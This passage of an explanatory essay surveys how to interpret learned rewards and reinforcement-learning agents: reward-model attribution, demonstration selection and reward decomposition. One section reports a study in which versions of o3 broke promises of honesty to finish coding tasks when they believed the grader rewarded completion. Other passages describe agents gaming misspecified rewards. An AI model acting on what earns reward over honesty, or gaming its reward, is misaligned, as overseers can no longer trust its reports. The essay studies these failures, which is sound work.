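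They also compared the models with people, using data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a model and the visitors about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. We should expect some disagreement with the visitors, because they weren't a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. The differences between the models are harder to justify, because developers trained them for much the same purpose.

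The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the one for the best. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few evasive answers such as "depends" scored high on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and this still held in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question, after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is.

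The token at the top of the ranking is the optimal one-token answer, but longer answers make the problem sequential. The language model picks one token at a time, the state is the text so far, and the reward comes only when the answer is complete. Each action adds its token to the text, so the dynamics are trivial, but there are too many trajectories to check them all. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 17 quadrillion three-token answers.

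For these longer answers, the one-token ranking gives the reward for stopping after a token, not the Q-value of beginning with it. In one model, the single word "LOVE" scores 4.6, near the top of the ranking. Christian and colleagues used a guided search to find three-token answers to the same question, and one of them, "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, scored 9.4. Nobody could have predicted that from the single-token scores. A trained language model may still not write such an answer, because developers usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original way of writing.

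A conversation is sequential in a fuller sense, because the user's next message depends on the answer. A score for one answer reflects its effect on later turns only to the extent that the people who compared answers considered those turns.

### Looking inside a reward model

Scores alone don't reveal how a network arrives at them. With the *reward-lens* library, an engineer can split a score into contributions from the parts of the network. A reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers h, and its score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

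r = w · h + b.

In each layer, an attention block combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block processes the result. Each block adds its output to h, so the score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each block, one from the input, and the constant b.

Mohammed Nadaf, who wrote the library, applied it to two reward models, each with 32 layers and therefore 64 components. For every quality he examined, such as helpfulness or safety, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers. This could suggest that the models evaluate answers in that block.

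He then tested this by replacing a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse answer and rerunning the rest of the network. For a pair that tested helpfulness, the last three feed-forward blocks made the largest contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but the score changed most when he replaced components in the first two layers (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1). Over three pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late component, whereas nothing later can make up for damage to the early layers.

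Six pairs are too few for precise figures, but they are enough to show that a large contribution isn't evidence of a large effect. This is tempting to ignore because splitting a score takes about 10 seconds, while testing all 64 components takes about half an hour.

Neither method identifies what the score responds to. To investigate this, Nadaf extracted directions in h that represent concepts and added them to the network's activity. In one model, adding more of any of the six concepts steadily raised the score, even though two of them, confidence and hedging, ought to have opposite effects. Perhaps the extracted directions share something that their names don't capture, such as general fluency.

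The library can't yet attribute the scores of reward models that judge an answer step by step. Scores for single steps also need careful interpretation, because a step can score highly either for being a goal in itself or for leading to one.

### When a useful step scores like a goal

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a choice between foods to show how a learned reward can go wrong. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes the means for the end will serve her more vegetables.

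The same confusion can arise when people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual fitting procedure assumes that people add up only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider where the clip leads, so that they judge it by

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the value of the final state, meaning the later reward they expect from there. If people compare single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the usual procedure learns V plus a constant instead of r. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. The result of Skalse and colleagues, that comparing clips of any length can reveal the reward exactly, doesn't apply here because people no longer choose in the way the procedure assumes.

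If a reward gives an agent V for being in a state and, unlike potential shaping, deducts nothing when the agent leaves, the agent can collect V repeatedly without ever reaching the goal.

The paper uses a problem with three states to show how bad this can be. In the waiting state, the agent gets a reward of 0 and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches a stepping stone, for a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the waiting state.

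For instance, suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that a learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for going round. Under the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone would keep the agent there.

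Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small fixed share of V in the learned reward causes this failure if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at a step towards it. Their proof covers only this example and uses average reward, not discounted return. They admit that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V, so it is unclear how often failures this severe occur in practice.

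The delivery robot's reward could have arisen in a similar way. Suppose people cared only about parcels, but preferred clips in which the robot passed the checkpoint because it lay on the road to the customers. A network fitted to their choices might then give 10 for a delivery and 1 for the checkpoint. A surrogate tree with a leaf worth 1 and an occlusion map highlighting the checkpoint would both describe this network correctly. But a reader could easily mistake the 1 for something that people want, or for harmless credit for progress, even though with γ = 0.95 it would make the robot lap forever.

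An engineer can sometimes settle the question by giving the network a handmade transition in which the robot passes the checkpoint without a parcel. If the score falls, the network was probably giving credit for the delivery to come. If it stays at 1, the engineer learns little, because people may care about the checkpoint itself, or the training data may never have included a robot without a parcel.

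## Showing the behaviour through demonstrations and selected moments

Once someone has computed or trained a policy for a reward, they can show people what the policy does, which can expose faults that a probe misses. If a robot took every parcel to a neighbour's door because its reward network overvalued doing so, one short recording would show the mistake.

The delivery robot makes all its choices at one junction, but a policy for driving or a video game covers thousands of states or more. Nobody can watch the agent in all of them, and full recordings are mostly uneventful, so a few clips have to stand for the rest. One way to choose them is to find the moments when the agent's choice matters most. Another is to find clips from which a viewer can work out the reward.

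### Choosing the moments that matter most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm for the first approach. It scores every state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value there:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

The gap in value between taking a turn and missing it is small in a city if the next turn is nearly as good, but large at a motorway exit. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.95, lapping is worth 20 and delivering 10, so the junction's importance is 10. With γ = 0.8, delivering is worth 10 and lapping once before delivering is worth 9, so the importance is 1.

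The algorithm builds a summary while the agent acts in a simulator:

1. Compute the importance of each state that the agent reaches.
2. Add the state if the summary still has room. If the summary is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
3. Store the states just before and after it as well, so that viewers can see what is going on.
4. Skip the next stretch of the simulation, so that clips don't overlap.

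In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with 10 of the 40 coming after the important state.

The most important states may all look alike, so a summary of five clips may be hardly more useful than a single clip. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This can keep a less important but different state in the summary. The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are.

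Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better player. In the first experiment, 40 people compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips and the first clips of a game.

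The odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. But the improvement over random clips was statistically significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The first clips misled people when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

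The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse clips as with the basic ones. People often explained this choice by citing an event they had seen, such as a ghost catching the 200-game agent. Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give too much weight to such events, since a summary doesn't show how often they happen. People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

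Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules of the game before starting, so they already knew what earned points. The experiments are good evidence that selected clips help people judge how well an agent pursues a known reward, but they can't show whether the clips would help people discover an unknown one.

The importance score also has weaknesses, which Amir and Amir acknowledge. It depends on the worst action available, even if no sensible agent would take it. Suppose the delivery robot's route to the junction crosses a bridge, where driving into the river carries a penalty of 100. The score would then rate crossing the bridge as far more important than the choice at the junction, and the summary would show only the robot driving straight ahead. The score also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so if the agent is poorly trained, the summary may leave out the states people would most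 want to see. Sanneman and Shah nevertheless planned to use this score to select the states where they would split Q-values by reward term.

### Two clips that narrow down a reward

Choosing clips to teach someone a reward requires knowing what they would infer from each clip. Researchers usually model the viewer as doing inverse reinforcement learning, which means fitting a reward to demonstrations. Here, a person learns from the robot's demonstrations, rather than the other way round.

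Suppose a viewer knows that the delivery robot's reward depends on deliveries and checkpoints, but doesn't know the weights. The viewer also knows the circuit and that γ = 0.95. In the first clip, the circuit is safe and the robot drives laps. In the second, each lap has a 10% chance of a breakdown, and the robot delivers instead.

| Possible weights | Safe circuit | 10% chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
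| delivery 10, checkpoint 0 | deliver | deliver |
| delivery 0, checkpoint 1 | lap | lap |
| delivery 10, checkpoint 2 | lap | lap |
| delivery 10, checkpoint 1 | lap | deliver |

After the first clip, three of the four rewards are still possible, including one that gives nothing for deliveries. The second clip rules out all but the true reward.

The same reasoning works for all possible weights. Endless laps on the safe circuit pass the checkpoint a discounted total of 20 times, whereas an immediate delivery counts as one delivery. The first clip therefore implies

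20 × w(checkpoint) ≥ w(delivery).

With breakdowns, endless laps pass the checkpoint a discounted 6.9 times, so the second clip implies

w(delivery) ≥ 6.9 × w(checkpoint).

Together, they show that a delivery is worth between 6.9 and 20 checkpoints. Clips can reveal only the ratio of the two weights, because doubling both leaves the behaviour the same.

Clips of other circuits would narrow the range further. The robot still laps when the chance of a breakdown is 5% and delivers when it is 6%, so clips of these two circuits would show that a delivery is worth between 9.3 and 10.3 checkpoints. However, a viewer would have to know both percentages and do the arithmetic, so clips that are ideal for a perfect reasoner may be useless to a person.

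### Teaching a driving style

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem with a simulated car. The car's reward has weights for five features, such as closeness to another car, acceleration and progress towards its goal. An aggressive car and a cautious one drive alike on an empty road, so a viewer can't tell them apart from a clip. When the car has to merge into a lane occupied by another car, it can speed up and cut in front or brake and merge behind, and its choice helps a viewer tell whether it is aggressive or cautious.

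The viewer starts with a probability for every candidate set of weights θ and updates it after each clip:

P(θ | clips) ∝ P(θ) × P(clip 1 | θ) × P(clip 2 | θ) × …

The algorithm selects up to ten clips from 21,216 traffic situations, each time adding the clip that most increases the probability of the true weights.

The algorithm's choice of clips depends on P(clip | θ), the model of how the viewer judges a clip. An exact viewer rules out any weights under which the clip isn't optimal. The algorithm selected only one clip for this viewer because every other candidate set of weights would have made the car drive at least slightly differently in that situation, though a real viewer could hardly see such differences.

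Huang and colleagues therefore modelled approximate viewers, who tolerate small differences between the clip and the best trajectory for a candidate θ. Some rule out θ only when the difference exceeds a limit, while others judge θ gradually less likely as the difference grows. The difference can be measured by the gap in reward, the average distance between the car's positions in the two trajectories, or whether the car follows the same strategy, such as merging behind.

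To test the models on people, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 participants online and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. Participants watched clips chosen for one of the models, then saw six new situations. For each, they picked the one of four trajectories that matched the car's driving style. The score was their confidence in their choice, counted as negative when they were wrong.

Clips chosen for a viewer who compares positions and rules out candidates beyond a limit gave the best results, significantly better than the single clip chosen for the exact viewer. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked the best model after seeing the scores, so its advantage may partly be luck. In a follow-up with 28 more participants after exclusions, its clips also did not do significantly better than eight clips from random situations.

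People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. They seemed to assume that the car would always do what they had seen it do. Anyone who sees only the delivery robot's first clip could make the same mistake and expect the robot to lap on every circuit.

Huang and colleagues then changed the algorithm to add clips of any strategy it hadn't yet shown. With 53 new participants after exclusions, clips chosen using the best viewer model and this coverage rule beat random clips, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before any correction for multiple comparisons). Random clips that covered every strategy didn't significantly beat ordinary random clips. These results are weak evidence for any particular model of the viewer, but there is a stronger case for showing both sides of a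 trade-off, because across situations people's scores were closely related to whether they had seen the relevant strategy (r = 0.83).

### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which clips to show based on what a viewer expects after seeing earlier ones. In their example, a delivery robot is penalised 1 for each action and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes a detour of two extra actions to avoid mud, so a viewer learns that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. The viewer may then expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. On a map where the detour would take four extra actions, the robot drives through the mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four actions.

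Standard inverse reinforcement learning would compare that second path with paths that differ by one action and then continue optimally. On the mud map, this produces some strange alternatives, such as avoiding mud at first and driving through it later, which no weights in this problem would make optimal. Lee and colleagues instead compare it with the path that the viewer expects:

1. Start with a model of which weights the viewer considers possible.
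2. Draw a sample of these weights and compute how the robot would behave under each.
3. For every available demonstration, find the weights that a viewer with those expectations could rule out.
4. Show the demonstration that reduces the remaining range the most, update the model and repeat until no demonstration reduces it further.

In the delivery robot example, this method would suit a viewer who has seen the robot do laps on the safe circuit and concluded that only checkpoints count. That viewer expects more laps when there are breakdowns, so the next clip to show is the one in which the robot delivers.

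Lee and colleagues' study had 216 participants, four of whom they removed as outliers. Participants learned three tasks, each from five to seven demonstrations. The researchers told them the reward features but not the weights, and disguised the objects as abstract shapes so that they could not guess that mud was bad. After each task, participants predicted the robot's best path on six new maps. Lee and colleagues counted a map as difficult if few of the weights a viewer was likely to be considering would lead to the correct path.

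Participants found the best path on 86% of easy maps, 71% of medium ones and 40% of difficult ones. Those who saw demonstrations that contradicted their expectations did better on difficult maps (44% versus 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% versus 90%), and the overall difference was not significant. They also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected.

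They also tried introducing the features gradually, but this had no significant effect on the number of correct predictions. With only three features per task, there may have been little to gain from this.

An ideal learner would have learned the weights equally precisely from every set of demonstrations, but people still got most of the difficult maps wrong. The scores alone don't show whether they failed to infer the weights, or inferred them and then failed to plan with them. Showing behaviour was supposed to avoid the second problem.

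Lee's 2024 thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, adds tests and feedback between groups of demonstrations. The system uses the learner's answers to update its estimate of what they believe, so it can choose demonstrations that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

### Whose behaviour is in the clip?

The clips of the driving car and the mud-crossing robot show optimal behaviour, which the researchers computed from the reward. The Pac-Man clips show trained agents, whose behaviour can differ a great deal from what the reward favours.

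Suppose γ = 0.95, the circuit is safe, and training stopped so early that the delivery robot always delivers instead of lapping. Clips of this robot would reassure an engineer that the reward works, even though a robot trained for longer would learn to lap. A viewer who assumed the behaviour was optimal would also infer that a delivery is worth at least 20 checkpoints, when it is worth 10. HIGHLIGHTS would give the junction little importance. Because this robot will deliver the next time it reaches the junction, one lap followed by a delivery is worth 10.5 and an immediate delivery is worth 10, so the importance is 0.5, compared with 10 under the optimal policy.

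Bad behaviour is just as ambiguous because, as Jenner and Gleave point out, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training. Comparing returns can sometimes show which is at fault. If another policy earns more under the same reward, training did not find the policy the reward favours most. An engineer could discover this by running a robot that always laps and seeing that it earns 20, while the trained robot earns 10. If the bad behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour, the reward favours the wrong one, as the score did in the boat race. When the agent behaves badly and earns little, the engineer may have to fix the training before learning anything about the reward.

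A rollout also covers only one environment. Both teaching methods depend on clips from several environments, but Jenner and Gleave point out that it is often hard to specify all the environments in which a reward will have to work.

A new environment may also reveal that a trained agent learned something other than the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. This looked correct in its training levels, so a viewer watching a clip from one of them could not have told where the agent would go if someone moved the coin. An optimal policy for the reward would still go to the coin.

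### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that we shouldn't assume a trained agent pursues its reward. He was discussing methods that adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely when reward follows them. These methods use the reward function during training, but the finished agent doesn't have to represent it. If the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 whenever it hands over a parcel, training strengthens whatever led to the handover, such as turning towards the address on the label. The robot can become very good at delivering parcels this way without seeking the reward for its own sake.

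Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't particularly favour those that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies it. If every customer had a red door, rewarding deliveries would also select for robots that drive to red doors. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that learning reaches an optimal policy, but their conditions, such as trying every action often enough, don't hold for agents in the real world.

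If Turner is right, an accurate summary of optimal behaviour still describes what the reward favours, but it is a poor basis for claims about a trained agent's goals. Predicting how the agent will behave in a new environment would require studying the agent itself.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. Planning is the clearest case. A robot that runs value iteration before it acts compares actions by the reward they lead to. If someone raises its reward for a delivery from 10 to 30, it switches from lapping to delivering with no further training. The optimal policy predicts such an agent's behaviour well as long as the agent's model of the environment is accurate and it has time to finish planning.

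Language models raise another problem for Turner's argument, because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this, and that training might therefore strengthen existing reasoning about reward. He still expects that ordinary training won't make reward an agent's main goal.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for such reasoning in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

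| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

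This is strong evidence against the idea that trained models never act on beliefs about what earns reward. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim, because Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. The experiment also changed the models' beliefs about a grader, and didn't test whether they would tamper with the reward signal.

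*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out three rival predictions: that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, that they will have a mixture of habits shaped by it, or that they will have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three kinds of system would behave in highly rewarded ways during training, so ordinary clips couldn't settle the dispute either. Distinguishing them requires a situation in which they would act differently, just as the circuit with breakdowns was needed to distinguish rewards that all made the robot lap. Højmark and colleagues created such a situation by changing the model's beliefs through training rather than stating a grader's preference in the prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test.

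## Tracing behaviour back to the terms of the reward

A clip of the delivery robot driving laps shows what the robot does, but not which part of its reward makes lapping worthwhile. If the reward is a sum of named terms, reward decomposition can identify that part by splitting the Q-value of each action into one component per term. A person can then see how much of the expected return comes from checkpoints, how much from deliveries and so on.

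Suppose the robot's reward has a third term, a battery cost of 0.1 per lap. With γ = 0.95 and a safe circuit, endless laps are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.95) = 18. This is still more than the 10 for a delivery, so the robot keeps lapping. Its choice at the junction splits up like this:

| Action | Checkpoint | Battery | Delivery | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap | 20 | −2 | 0 | 18 |
| Deliver | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

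### One Q-value per term

The parts add up to the Q-value whenever the reward is a sum, r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ. The return of a trajectory is then the sum of m smaller returns, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(r₁ + … + rₘ)] = E[Σ γᵗr₁] + … + E[Σ γᵗrₘ] = Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a),

where Σ runs over the time steps t. All these expectations are over the same trajectories, in which the agent starts in s, takes action a and then follows one policy π. In the table, all three parts for "lap" assume that the robot goes on lapping.

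*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) uses this sum to build an agent out of simpler ones. Each simpler agent learns Q-values for its own reward, and a central program chooses the action with the highest total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) explains decisions by showing people the separate Q-values as a bar chart.

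### Why the terms need a common policy

To speed up training, a learning method called HRA computes each part separately, as if its term were the whole reward. Each part is then based on the best policy for its own term, and these policies may be incompatible.

For the robot's "lap", the checkpoint part is still 20, which assumes endless laps. But the delivery part becomes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which assumes a delivery after one lap, and the battery part becomes −0.1, because stopping after one lap saves the rest of the battery cost. The total is 29.4, when no policy can earn more than 18. The general reason is that choosing the best next action separately for each term can only raise the sum:

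Σ maxₐ Q_c(s′, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ Q_c(s′, a), with the sums running over the terms c.

The robot would still make the right choice here, but its chart would show 9.5 from a delivery that it never makes. With γ = 0.8, it would also make the wrong choice. The parts for "lap" would be 5, −0.1 and 8, totalling 12.9, so lapping would look better than the 10 for a delivery. The comparison is the same after every lap, so the robot would never deliver and would earn 4.5 instead of 10.

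In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such states attractors and report finding them with an agent that collected fruit in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent had separate Q-values for each possible fruit. With γ = 0.9, it went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It could still reach every fruit from there, but moving towards one meant moving away from others.

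The remedy is to evaluate every term under the policy that is best for the total. In the version that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, the agent first finds the next action with the highest total,

a⁺ = the action a′ that maximises Σ Q_c(s′, a′),

and then moves each Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). They proved that the parts converge to their correct values under the optimal policy, provided that the problem is small enough to store every value in a table and the agent keeps trying every action.

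They compared this method with HRA in a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The HRA agent reached the square just below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until the episode ended. It did this because taking the treasure would end the episode, while its Q-values for gold were calculated as if the agent could still fetch the gold after any other move. The bars correctly showed why the agent pushed against the wall, but they were wrong about what it would collect by doing so.

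A common policy can also be the wrong one to evaluate. Sarsa, another learning algorithm, evaluates the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. If the delivery robot delivered at random 5% of the time during training, the delivery part of "lap" would be 4.9. The chart would still show 4.9 after training, when the random moves stop and the robot never delivers.

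### Weights and contributions

For a linear reward, you can take each weight outside the expectation:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ × E[fᵢ at step 0 + γ × fᵢ at step 1 + γ² × fᵢ at step 2 + …].

A term's contribution is therefore its weight times the discounted total of its feature that the policy collects. For the robot, the checkpoint term has a weight of 1 and contributes 20 over endless laps, while the delivery term has a weight of 10 and contributes 10, so a term's weight doesn't measure its importance.

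Contributions also don't depend on units. Measuring the robot's laps in metres reduced the weight from 1 to 0.005, but the contribution would still be 20.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent received a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

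However, a large contribution doesn't always affect the choice. If the robot received a one-off bonus of 50 for its next action, whichever it chose, the bonus would have the tallest bar for both actions but wouldn't favour either. Explaining a choice requires comparing the bars of two actions.

### Finding the smallest sufficient set of reasons

Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract each part of one action's Q-value from the matching part of the other's. Subtracting the values for delivering from those for lapping gives +20 for the checkpoint, −2 for the battery and −10 for delivery. These differences add up to 8, the gap between the two Q-values.

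With three terms, a person can read all the differences. With ten or more, the list may be too long, so the researchers define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains a small set of advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and a small set of disadvantages that shows why all these advantages are necessary. To find it:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. Call the total d.
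2. Take positive differences, largest first, until their sum is greater than d. These are the advantages to report.
3. Add up the reported advantages except the smallest. Call this total v.
4. Take negative differences, largest first, until their combined size is greater than v. These are the disadvantages to report.

For the robot, d = 2 + 10 = 12. The checkpoint's 20 exceeds 12, so it is the only advantage to report. Leaving it out gives v = 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds that, so the procedure takes the larger one, delivery. The explanation is that the robot laps for the checkpoint reward despite giving up the delivery reward, and it omits the battery.

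The result depends on how the designers divide up the reward. Suppose they replaced the 1 for the checkpoint with 0.5 for the checkpoint and 0.5 for returning to the junction. The robot would earn as much as before on a safe circuit, but the differences would now be +10, +10, −2 and −10. Neither advantage alone is greater than 12, so the explanation must include both. Then v = 10, and delivery's 10 isn't greater than 10, so it must also include both disadvantages. The explanation now contains all four terms and is no shorter than the full list, even though the robot and its earnings are the same.

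Juozapaitis and colleagues used these explanations to inspect an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. For a decision near the landing pad, they expected the crash penalty to matter most. Instead, the explanation consisted of bonuses for low speed and closeness to the pad, which the designers had added to help training. The same was generally true of other decisions. If these bonuses had the form of potential shaping, each would contribute −Φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in a state, so its differences between actions would be zero. So either the bonuses don't have this form or the learned Q-values were inaccurate.

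The values of individual reward terms can also reveal errors that are hidden in the total. In the spacecraft task, HRA learned large positive values for terms that are only ever penalties, whose true values cannot be positive. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

### Do reward bars help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

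Participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, one also saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps of what influenced the agent's Q-values, and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

Only the group that saw both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086).

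The two kinds of explanation seemed to help people notice different things about the agent. Most people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score had seen bars, while most of those who noticed that it changed its behaviour when close to death had seen maps. Bars show which terms favour an action but not which parts of the situation those terms depend on. At one decision where the agent's own health mattered, everyone who had seen only bars predicted the wrong attack.

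Eight participants, all of whom had seen bars, noticed that the agent's Q-values predicted heavy penalties for attacking its allies, although it attacked them only when it had no alternative. This happened because the agent was trained with Sarsa, and its Q-values still included the attacks on allies that it sometimes made at random during training. The bars therefore helped some people find a flaw in the Q-values, but they would have misled anyone who took them as a forecast.

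Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also report in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that the combined explanation took disproportionate mental effort.

Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars help people more when they are shown for well-chosen states. They ran one study with a driving simulation (127 participants after screening) and another with Ms. Pac-Man (159). Half the conditions used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action matters a lot, and the other half used randomly sampled states. Within each half, participants saw either short videos or still images with reward bars. They then judged which of two reward terms each agent prioritised,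 such as driving fast or changing lanes.

Bars improved these judgements in both studies, whichever way the states were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS improved on random videos only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when priorities were close. For a driving agent that got 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rates were:

| States shown | Videos | Images with reward bars |
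|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for the two figures with bars overlap a lot, so this is weak evidence for the combination.

I would also be careful not to read too much into the main result. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well, since they display an agent's priorities almost directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars showed the values the agent used to choose each action, but not necessarily the rewards it would go on to collect.

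Showing what would happen after each action can fill part of this gap. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) paired the bars with two short futures, one after the agent's choice and one after its second-best action. In two studies with the driving simulation, people who saw both the bars and the futures understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one of them.

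### Rewards without terms

Reward decomposition requires a reward with separate terms. Bewley and colleagues' reward trees meet this requirement because each leaf can count as a term, but a neural network that outputs a single number does not. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which explains agents with altered images instead, notes the drawback that developers have to design both the agent and the reward for decomposition.

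If the reward is code, a language model may be able to find the terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model the reward code and a short description of the task, and asks it for a version that returns each component separately, with a list of names. A program can run both versions on the same transitions to check that the components add up to the original reward, but it can't check whether the names are apt or the division is useful. The robot's split checkpoint reward shows that a different division can change the explanation.

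### Other policies and other moments

A decomposition describes one policy, so it can mislead about what would happen if someone changed the weights. Suppose the robot's reward for a delivery is 30, which makes delivering at once the best policy. One lap followed by a delivery is then worth 1 − 0.1 + 28.5 = 29.4. If an engineer lowers the delivery reward to 10 and rescales the bars, the delivery part of "lap" becomes 9.5 and the total 10.4. The bars correctly show that lapping now beats delivering. But a retrained robot would lap for ever, for a return of 18, and never receive the 9.5. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) list this among the limits of their method in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

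The bars also don't show when the agent receives each reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by splitting each part by time step. For the delivery robot, this would show that lapping takes 16 laps to earn more than an immediate delivery. Someone who knew the robot would be switched off after ten laps could then see that the comparison of 18 with 10 doesn't apply.

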